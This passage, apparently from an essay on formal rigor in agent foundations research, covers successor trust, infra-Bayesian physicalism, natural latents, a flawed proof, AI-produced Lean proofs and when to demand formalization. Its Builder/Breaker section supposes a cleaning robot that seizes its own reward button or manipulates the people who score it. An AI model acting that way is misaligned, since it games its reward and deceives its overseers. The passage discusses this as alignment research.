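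Subsystem alignment is the vaguest of the four problems. An agent searching for a solution may find one that is itself searching for something else. Demski and Garrabrant admit that "search" and "optimization" are ambiguous, and they apply both terms to any algorithm that we can naturally interpret as working hard to find something that scores well. People will disagree about which algorithms those are, so nobody can yet prove that a design has no such part. Demski and Garrabrant also think all four problems belong to a single concept, embedded agency. That may be true, but it is hard to check until someone defines the concept.

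### Trusting a successor

People plan the route to a new city without planning each step, because they trust themselves to work out the details later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of trust mathematically in 2013. In a simple version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove in some formal system that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that uses the same system and rule but finds proofs faster. The natural argument for building it has three steps.

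1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the system proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove step 2 within the system, at least for claims about safety. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P*. So it can trust the successor only about actions it has already checked, which leaves it little reason to build a successor. We also cannot add step 2 as an axiom that covers the enlarged system's own proofs, because Löb's theorem would then let the system prove every statement, including 1 + 1 = 3.

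The agent could instead give its successor a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be some ordinary system, and let each *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> be *T*<sub>*n*</sub> plus the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses *T*<sub>100</sub> can trust a successor that uses *T*<sub>99</sub>, and so on down. The hundredth successor uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't trust any successor.

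Agents can also trust each other too easily, as in the procrastination paradox. Suppose somebody has to press a button, no matter when, and a new agent comes on duty every day forever. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can establish that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Each also trusts the next agent's reasoning. Monday's agent argues that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or establish that somebody later will. Either way, somebody presses it after Monday, so Monday's agent does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

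None of these agents runs into a contradiction, since on any day a later agent might still press the button. If there were a last day, the reasoning would be harmless, because the last agent would have nobody to leave the button to.

Two precise definitions of the sensible-sounding rule "trust a successor that reasons as you do" contain errors. One is contradictory, and the other allows agents to put off a task forever. Researchers found the first error using Löb's theorem and the second using a toy example with an obvious right answer. An experiment would have been a poor way to find the second error, because an agent that has put off a task for a year might still do it tomorrow. According to Demski and Garrabrant, researchers have avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best one.

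### An agent that could not object to anything

AIXI describes the world in terms of its own observations, which makes some absurd theories look simple. One such theory is that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in the agent's camera is ever the same color. This theory is short when stated in terms of what the camera shows, but it would be extremely long in terms of particles, because cameras aren't basic objects in physics.

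In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) tried to remove this bias with a theory that draws no line between the agent and the world. Their agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the result. It runs 7 × 9 when somebody works out the answer in their head or sets out 63 things in a seven-by-nine grid. On this view, a person's experience is also a computation, though a very large one, so the agent can care about people it isn't observing.

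The agent needs a rule for inferring, from a description of the physical world, which computations are running. Kosoy and Appel's rule gives a set of possibilities, and the agent prepares for the worst of them. But whenever the set includes a possibility in which certain computations run, it also includes possibilities in which more computations run, up to all of them. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

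It restricts the agent's values, because the agent can act on a wish for something to happen but not on a wish to prevent something. For example, if a program will simulate a person in pain, the agent might count that as a loss of 10 and be able to stop the program at a loss of 1. If it stops the program, the set still includes the possibility that the universe runs the computation anyway, so the worst case is a loss of 11. If it does nothing, the worst case is a loss of 10, so it lets the program run. If instead the program would simulate a happy person, and the agent loses 10 if it does *not* run, then running it at a loss of 1 reduces the worst-case loss from 10 to 1, because the set never leaves out a computation that is physically taking place.

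The theory conflicts with most people's view that some experiences are worse than none. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to it, and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

This was also an error in a definition. Kosoy and Appel had proved nothing false, and they found the problem themselves by working out what their definition implied and comparing that with what people want. The problem is not apparent from the informal idea that an agent should care about which computations the universe runs.

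The restriction came from one definition. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a replacement for that definition in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and kept the rest of the theory. His rule starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the physical facts allow, and adds only what the theory's other conditions require. If the agent in the example stops the program, the set no longer includes the possibility that the program runs anyway. The agent then loses 1 instead of 10, so it pays. Ogren proves that his rule always produces a valid hypothesis about computations, and that applying the rule to such a hypothesis leaves it unchanged.

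Ogren also argues that the theory probably captures something deep because it handles several problems it wasn't designed for, such as caring about people nobody is observing. Garrabrant and colleagues made a similar argument for logical induction, but they had a proof of each property. Several of Ogren's solutions are informal claims about what the mathematics means, so they are weaker evidence.

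### Concepts that two agents can share

Two agents can make identical predictions but explain them very differently. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X* and *Y*. Each explains them with a latent variable, meaning something they don't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each latent accounts for everything *X* and *Y* have in common, so that *X* and *Y* are independent for anyone who knows it. They call this condition mediation.

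A latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that we can work it out from *X* alone and from *Y* alone. The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. We can measure it in either half of the container, and once we know it, the details of one half give us almost no information about the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, then it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*), for some functions *f* and *g*. Given Bob's latent, *X* and *Y* are independent, so *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Given Bob's latent, Alice's therefore has only one possible value.

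Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent is natural. Bob could use *X* as his latent, since *Y* gives him no more information about *X* once he knows *X*. Alice's latent translates into *X* only if it is a function of *X*. Bob could also have used *Y*, so her latent must be a function of *Y* as well.

The guarantee also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. Their theorem implies that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

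This definition has better support than most in agent foundations, because Wentworth and Lorell showed that no other condition would work. Concluding that people and AI systems share their concepts would still be an interpretation error. The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, divide the world into the same *X* and *Y*, and use latents that account for the whole connection between *X* and *Y*. Researchers would have to check each of these assumptions for real agents.

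### From loose to strict

Wentworth and Lorell had started with a looser definition, which they call stochastic. It still requires mediation, but it replaces redundancy with the condition that *Y* gives no further information about the latent once *X* is known, and vice versa. For example, a latent made up of a gas's temperature and the result of an unrelated coin toss isn't natural in the strict sense, because neither half of the container reveals the toss. It does meet the looser definition, because neither half adds any information about the latent to what the other reveals.

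In this case we get a strict natural latent by leaving out the toss. Wentworth and Lorell knew that something like this always works when the conditions hold exactly, and they conjectured that it also works when they hold approximately. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, which would let them use either the looser definition, which is easier to test on data, or the strict one, which gives a cleaner guarantee.

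They received no winning entry, and on August 22 they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which they expected to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". They also wrote *Natural Latents* for the strict definition alone, because they believed they had shown that this lost no generality. The theorems in that paper are unaffected because they don't use the failed proof, but the forum version now has a note that the reason for choosing the strict definition had "a fatal flaw".

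### The ninefold bound

The flaw was in the first stage of the proof, which Wentworth and Lorell had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. To resample a latent, we discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given *Y*. The draw doesn't use *X*, so once we know *Y*, *X* gives no further information about the new value. One of the two redundancy conditions therefore holds exactly. The error in the other condition is how much information *Y* adds about the new value once we know *X*. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that if both errors were at most ε before resampling, this one is at most 9ε afterward.

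They measured errors by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

which grows as the odds *Q* that someone expects get worse as a guide to the true odds *P*. It is a standard measure, but it does not behave like a distance. In particular, a short step from *A* to *B* and a short step from *B* to *C* can add up to an enormous one from *A* to *C*. The proof was meant to get around this.

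1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace the latent by a blank 999 times out of 1,000. This divides every error by exactly 1,000, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the bound holds whenever the errors are tiny, it must therefore hold always.
2. **Switch to a true distance.** When *P* and *Q* are very close, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is approximately 2 Σ(√*p* − √*q*)². That is twice the square of an ordinary distance, so ordinary geometry applies.
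3. **Add up the steps.** Three steps lead from the new latent's odds given *Y* to its odds given *X*. If each has a length of at most *d*, where 2*d*² = ε, the whole journey is at most 3*d* long, and 2(3*d*)² = 9ε.

Step 1 is correct, and so is the formula in step 2 when each ratio *p*/*q* is close to 1. But the shrinking in step 1 doesn't change these ratios. If *p* is 50 times *q*, it is still 50 times *q* after we divide both by 1,000.

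To see how much this matters, suppose a coin is fair and someone expects heads with a different probability.

| Expected chance of heads | KL divergence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001% | 6.21 | 1.17 |

Shrinking divides the last two columns by the same number, so it doesn't improve the approximation. As the expected chance approaches zero, the true divergence grows without limit while the approximation stays below 1.18. The proof therefore bounded a quantity that can be arbitrarily many times smaller than the real error.

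### One in a trillion

The theorem itself was false, as well as the step in its proof, and an example with two alarms shows why. Each day, only the second alarm sounds with small probability *p*, both sound with probability *p*, and otherwise neither sounds. *X* and *Y* record whether the first and second alarms sound, and the latent is *X*.

Someone who knows *X* knows the latent, so that error is zero. Someone who knows only *Y* is sure of the latent if the second alarm is silent. If it sounds, which happens with probability 2*p*, the latent is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the error for someone who knows only *Y* is 2*p* bits.

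Now resample from *Y*. The new latent is 0 when the second alarm is silent and the result of a coin toss when it sounds. Someone who knows only that the first alarm was silent thinks the new latent is almost certainly 0, with a chance of about *p*/2 that it is 1. Learning that the second alarm sounded raises this chance to a half. When *p* is small, the average amount that *Y* adds comes to about

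(*p*/2)(log₂(1/*p*) + 0.44) bits.

Dividing by the old error of 2*p* gives a ratio of (log₂(1/*p*) + 0.44)/4, which has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly. It is 2.6 when *p* is one in a thousand, 5.1 at one in a million and 7.6 at one in a billion. It passes 9 only when *p* is close to one in a hundred billion, and at one in a trillion it is 10.1. (The theorem assumed that no probability is exactly zero, but replacing the zeros here with far smaller numbers than *p* hardly changes anything.)

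People who tested the bound on a computer therefore had good reason to believe it. Wentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for the worst case and plotted the results next to their proof. They thought a better argument might lower the 9 to about 4. They had also found apparent counterexamples, in which a single outcome had nearly all the probability, but attributed them to numerical error. This was a reasonable guess, because rounding errors are common when the other outcomes have such small probabilities.

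Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had been planning to try for the $500 when the proof appeared. They decided to work through it instead, for practice, and to look for a smaller number than 9. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, say it took them about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to understand it. They had read the proof carefully and felt confident of every step when their own search produced a ratio above 10. One of them was also convinced that this was a numerical error, and spent a full day looking for the bug. They then repeated the calculation with software that can work to any number of digits, and the ratio was still above 10. (That software turned out to have a bug of its own, which occasionally dropped precision without warning, so they later switched to another program.)

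When they reported the problem, the reply under the original post was that the flaw was "not obviously" fatal, because the troublesome term in the approximation is multiplied by a probability that shrinks to zero. But the terms that the proof kept shrink just as fast. Within a few updates, the reply accepted the counterexample and showed that the ratio could grow without limit, so no larger constant could replace the 9. By then, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% sure they had found "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

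An independent check exposed this proof error after careful reading had missed it. That took about two months, whereas 29 years passed before anyone located the faulty sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper. Gillen and Harwood had a large advantage because Wentworth and Lorell had claimed a specific number. If Wentworth and Lorell had claimed only that resampling roughly preserves redundancy, a ratio of 10 might have looked like support. They also published the resampling step separately, so a critic could test it without understanding the rest of the proof.

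### Changing the measure

On October 31, 2025, Lorell published a replacement that measures errors by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Instead of comparing *P* with *Q* directly, it compares each of them with the midpoint *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = ½*D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½*D*(*Q*‖*M*).

The midpoint gives every outcome at least half the probability that *P* gives it, so *p*/*m* is never more than 2, however small *q* is. A single surprising outcome therefore can't make the total arbitrarily large. In the alarm example, the new error stays roughly proportional to *p*.

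The square root of this measure is a true distance, so Lorell could add up the steps without approximation. If *a* and *b* are the old redundancy errors, the remaining redundancy error after resampling is at most (2√*a* + √*b*)², which is never more than 5(*a* + *b*). He proved a similar bound for mediation. Overall, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the three old errors.

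The theorem is correct, but its new measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, was chosen partly because it made the proof work. Wentworth himself had warned against picking a definition for convenience. Lorell admitted that the measure looked somewhat ad hoc and said he wanted a better reason to use it. One reader objected that a measure should follow from what one is trying to measure, and that KL divergence is the right measure of the loss from expecting *Q* when the truth is *P*. If that loss is what matters when agents translate each other's concepts, the change that repaired the proof made the theorem about the wrong quantity.

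The original conjecture was still open under the old measure. Gillen and Harwood spent months on it without success, though they found strong numerical evidence for it. The best strict latent they could find never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best loose one. One of their strategies was to show that the loose error can't be much smaller than the least of three quantities: the information *X* and *Y* share, what is left of *X* given *Y*, and what is left of *Y* given *X*. A commenter ruled this out with an example in which *X* and *Y* are strings of 2*k* random bits that agree on the first *k* and are otherwise unrelated. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, so the error is zero, but each of the three quantities is *k* bits.

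Lorell published a new proof on August 11, 2026, and a note on the 2025 post now links to it. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in the proof-checking language Lean. It proves the conjecture under the original KL measure without relying on the false resampling bound. It also proves a formal version of the conjecture that another researcher had already written independently. This was a useful check because a machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement.

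Like Hodge's theorem, Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture was true although their proof was wrong. Their 80% estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for this part of the theory. The new proof shows that the strict latent's errors add up to at most 1,771 times those of the loose one. Others have since lowered this factor to 96 with the help of AI models, and someone has shown that it can't go below 1.948. Gillen and Harwood's figure of 1.82 was therefore a little too low, and a numerical search had again missed the worst cases.

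The theorem is useful only if its constant is small. Suppose a loose latent has errors that add up to 0.01 bits. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem guarantees only a strict latent with errors of at most 17.7 bits, a limit that is almost useless for a concept as simple as hot or cold. With a constant of 96, the limit is 0.96 bits, nearly the information in a fair coin toss. If someone can reduce the constant to 2, the limit will be 0.02 bits, and Wentworth and Lorell will have roughly the result they thought they had in August 2025.

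## When to demand formalization, now that AI has made proofs cheaper

Language models could help Lorell prove his conjecture about natural latents because he had already stated it exactly. Most ideas in agent foundations don't have an exact statement yet, so anyone who wants a colleague to be more exact has to judge whether the idea is ready. Researchers' advice on this is mostly about their own habits. Garrabrant waits until his ideas crystallize, and Wentworth wants at least three applications of a concept before he expects a good account of it. Someone reading another person's half-formed theory needs a different kind of rule.

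### Builder and Breaker

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski borrowed an imaginary dialogue that ARC had used in its research, in which a Builder proposes plans and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. Both players want a plan that works. Builder tries not to overlook a good plan, and Breaker tries not to let a bad one through.

Builder states a few assumptions, each as plausible as possible, and uses them to argue for a conclusion about safety. Breaker can describe a likely situation in which an assumption is false, or one in which every assumption is true but things still go badly. Builder then changes the plan, adds an assumption or gives a more detailed argument.

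Early on, Breaker can usually tell a simple story in which the whole plan fails. Later, Breaker may have only a "fiddly technical objection". Demski considers this a good sign, because the plan is now plausible on its own terms and nobody can judge it further without formalizing it. On this rule, researchers should formalize an idea only after it has survived informal criticism.

One of Demski's examples is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. We can turn his counterexamples into a short game about a cleaning robot.

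1. Builder: A person presses a button whenever the robot has left a room clean, and the robot's training rewards it for each press. After thousands of presses, the robot will want clean rooms.
2. Breaker: A robot that wants only the button presses would have earned the same rewards. Once it is able to, it might press the button itself.
3. Builder: We also ask people to score imaginary situations, and they give a low score to one in which the robot has seized the button. (Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed feedback of this kind.)
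4. Breaker: A robot that wants high scores from whoever does the scoring fits that evidence too. It might manipulate the people who judge the imaginary situations.
5. Builder: Then we assume that the robot can't influence those people.
6. Breaker: They have to read about what the robot might do, and the robot's behavior affects what they read. Does that count as influence?

The last objection is fiddly, and nobody can answer it without a definition of "influence". By now the players know that the definition has to separate information that helps the judges from information that manipulates them. They would not have known this if they had started by defining "influence".

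Demski thinks words like "agent", "optimization" and "values" need defining because they keep turning up in such games, but other words can stay vague. He admires the method of picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of options (also found in *Embedded Agency*) because it limits the risk of catastrophe whatever "catastrophe" means.

The rule depends on how good Breaker is. A weak critic may make only fiddly objections because the big one hasn't occurred to them. Demski thinks a critic who vaguely feels that a plan is doomed but can find only technical flaws should still point them out, since each flaw rules out one version of the plan. A fiddly objection can also be fatal. The flaw Gillen and Harwood found in 2025 concerned extremely improbable events, and it refuted the theorem. The signal therefore indicates that formal work is worth the effort, but doesn't predict how the work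 will turn out.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner complained that the game lets speculative dangers steer research. Each time researchers accept a counterexample, they limit themselves to plans that avoid it. After several rounds, they may be exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and no longer working on the real problem.

Turner gave the example of a network that has learned by prediction and imitation, and that engineers then reward for approaching diamonds. He conjectured that it would begin with a concept of a diamond but without a detailed picture of its own training. If the early rewards strengthened the diamond concept, the network might never develop a desire to control the reward. He accepted that he could be wrong, but thought researchers could learn a lot by identifying the concepts such a network uses and watching which ones the rewards strengthen. In his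 experience, people playing the game concluded that simple reward training obviously wouldn't work, when they should have asked under what conditions it would.

Demski replied that Builder can make this argument, and that if Breaker exposes a testable assumption, Builder can test it next. A counterexample also doesn't have to be decisive. Suppose a plan fails only if every coin in a set lands tails. With ten coins, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe. With billions of coins, Builder can ignore the possibility.

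Turner agreed that a game played this way would be productive, and said he had been criticizing the method as he remembered people practicing it. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski admitted he was biased against them because he didn't see how to generalize from today's systems to much more capable ones.

The dispute affects what researchers formalize. In the game about the robot, every move after the second depends on the assumption that a robot might come to want the button presses. If experiments showed that this hardly ever happens, even in more capable robots, the plan would no longer need a definition of "influence". Researchers can avoid a lot of mathematics by testing a counterexample before they build a defense against it.

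### A proof one day and a machine check the next

That mathematics now takes much less work to produce. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at the moment of sharpest focus. OpenAI's models proved it on October 18, 2026, and a version in Lean followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only in 2025.

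Machine checking used to be much slower. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) recalls that Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of one of his theorems in December 2020, and that a large team finished it in July 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September 2026 to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. Also in November, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes passed a machine check. He first announced the proof in 2013, and it grew to more than 500 pages. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. Voevodsky gave up much of his research because he lacked this kind of checking.

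*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that the hundreds of results OpenAI released on October 6 cost $100 to $1,000 each in computing. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems and reported full or partial solutions to 372, or about one in eleven. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per success was about $1,000 to $11,000. These were major open problems, and the lemmas in a typical agent foundations paper should usually be easier to prove.

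### What the check certifies

When a Lean proof compiles, a computer has verified that the formal statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions the statement includes. This all but rules out proof errors, but it doesn't show that the statement means what people think it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because no proof of the false claim will ever compile.

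A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by exploiting Lean's rule that subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. His version in effect asks for primes *p* and *q* such that *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. When *n* is 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The same primes work for every larger even number, and all six checking programs he used accepted the proof.

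These mistakes are easy to spot in a two-line statement. The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that they were right was that the theorem had a proof. The proof does support the definitions, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one of the groups had been defined wrongly, the correct one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the list too long, since even a list of all groups would include every simple one.

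Sometimes the code is about a different theorem. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code did so. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A Lean proof can also be correct without following the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the written proof to learn from it can't rely on the machine check.

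That proof also shows how an exact statement can miss the intended question. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether the equations ever "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. The official wording, from 2000, allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's model found a very contrived force that produces a blowup. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that this settles the official problem, but that most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one.

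A formally verified theorem can still fail to capture the concept it was meant to describe. Agent foundations researchers should expect this to happen more often than researchers who study fluid flow, because the concepts in agent foundations are less settled. For example, a Lean proof of Conant and Ashby's theorem would compile, but under the theorem's definition of a model, a heater that is always off would still count as a model of the weather.

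### Proof as a proxy

On September 11, 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and the other Fields medalists published their declaration that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. One of them was Pierre Deligne, who had checked Voevodsky's lectures line by line. They wrote that the proxy used to work because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now announce solutions too quickly for much of this to happen. The medalists feared that mass-producing statements labeled true or false could "destroy fertile ground", much as Thurston's theorems had once led mathematicians to leave the study of foliations.

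Timothy Nguyen expects their objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed many times. No individual could fully absorb the original classification of finite simple groups either. Interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians working together, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the complaint. It now calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

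For agent foundations, the medalists' point weakens one of the usual reasons to demand a proof. People learn what they have been assuming by trying to write a proof themselves, as Seidel did when he found uniform convergence by working through Cauchy's argument. A researcher who hands the job to a model may get a correct theorem and learn very little. But a model that repaired Cauchy's theorem would have had to state the extra condition, and a mathematician could have learned the concept by reading the new statement carefully. Anyone who demands a proof now also needs to ask its author to explain each assumption.

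### What agent foundations researchers get from AI

In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, John Wentworth wrote that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact the two of them needed. Occasionally the models could combine a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. They had also greatly sped up his coding. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense.

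Someone then asked whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any better. The reply was that it was too early to tell: both were definitely better at things earlier models already did fairly well, and testing was continuing. Wentworth's harsher verdict was about models that came before Fable, so it may already be out of date.

Lorell's Lean proof was one of the more favorable cases, because the models did not have to decide what a natural latent is. Mathematicians had likewise already stated OpenAI's 4,000 problems. Few of the important questions in agent foundations are in that form, so much of the hard work remains even when proofs are easier to produce.

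AI-assisted proofs can still help with definitions by making it easier to find out what a definition implies. Kosoy and Appel worked out themselves that their agent could not act on a wish to prevent anything. With enough help from a model, a researcher might test ten candidate definitions in the time that one used to take, and would have less reason to grow attached to any of them. But a person has to recognize when a consequence is absurd. Shimi's trap also becomes easier to fall into when a model can supply many correct theorems about the wrong object.

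### Four possible triggers

Suppose a researcher has an informal idea and has honestly labeled it as one. Four circumstances might still justify asking for more.

**Others are building on the claim.** Jaffe and Quinn would readily accept this as a reason to demand formalization, and Severi's papers show why. Atiyah would resist making it a rule and could point to the physicists who built on Dirac's delta function long before Schwartz defined it. Kosoy might object that the demand comes too late, since people can't reliably build on a claim until it is stated exactly.

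The best policy is to require a precise statement of a claim as soon as a second person relies on it, and a proof once several results depend on it. Requiring a proof could stop a project when proofs took a year, but AI models can now often write and check them, so anyone who has stated a lemma precisely has little excuse for not trying to prove it. This policy would probably have caught the 2025 error about natural latents before Wentworth and Lorell built on it. It would not have helped with coherence arguments, where people built on misreadings of correct theorems.

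Jaffe and Quinn would probably demand proofs wherever experiments can't provide an independent check. In agent foundations, that rule would apply to almost everything from the start. Garrabrant and Shimi would reject it because it would force people to choose definitions while they are still confused. Turner, who came to regret his own theorems about power, would add that formalization is a poor substitute for an independent check.

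Turner's point is stronger, because a proof can make up for a missing check on the reasoning but not on the definition. When neither can be checked, it is sensible to ask for less confidence and for a toy case with an obvious answer, such as the choice between $5 and $10.

Formalization is worth demanding when two plausible readings of an informal statement give different answers. Krakovna asked Turner to define "motivations" for this reason. Demski would object to applying this criterion too widely. He thinks many problems in the field are best stated informally while people are confused, because an informal statement allows for several formalizations.

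Both can be right if the demand applies to a particular claim rather than the whole subject. A researcher can leave "agent" open and still say which kind of agent a given argument is about. Often one sentence is enough, as when someone asked whether the person in MacAskill's simulation sees a bomb. Of the four triggers, this one takes the least effort and interferes least with exploration, but it works only if somebody notices the two readings. Few people had considered that the Navier–Stokes equations might blow up only with an outside force, and the difference began to matter only after a proof about one reading. A model that can quickly test whether two formal versions are equivalent would help.

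**A safety decision depends on it.** Demski would insist on exactness in this case, because humanity may get only one attempt at building a very powerful AI safely. He wants the final argument to specify what it assumes and what it guarantees, even if some of the assumptions are only probable. People could then count how many of them can fail. If there are three assumptions, and three separate arguments that each use a different pair, the plan survives the loss of any one. (He warns that people can inflate such a count by accepting weak arguments.)

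Shimi could reply that people in AI safety make useful decisions with concepts like deception that nobody has fully formalized. Turner would rather have good experiments than an exact argument about a danger that may not be real. Decisions also have deadlines, and an engineer who must choose between two training methods this month can't wait for a theory of agency.

Demski's answer to the deadline is that someone with no training and one day to design a bridge should usually deliver no design. This suggests asking for more exactness from the person who says a system is safe (Builder) than from the person who doubts it (Breaker), since Builder needs an argument that covers every case and Breaker needs only a plausible counterexample. Thorstad would still want exactness from doubters who ask for costly precautions because advanced AI will seek power. They are making a claim of their own, and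 he has shown that it can mean three different things.
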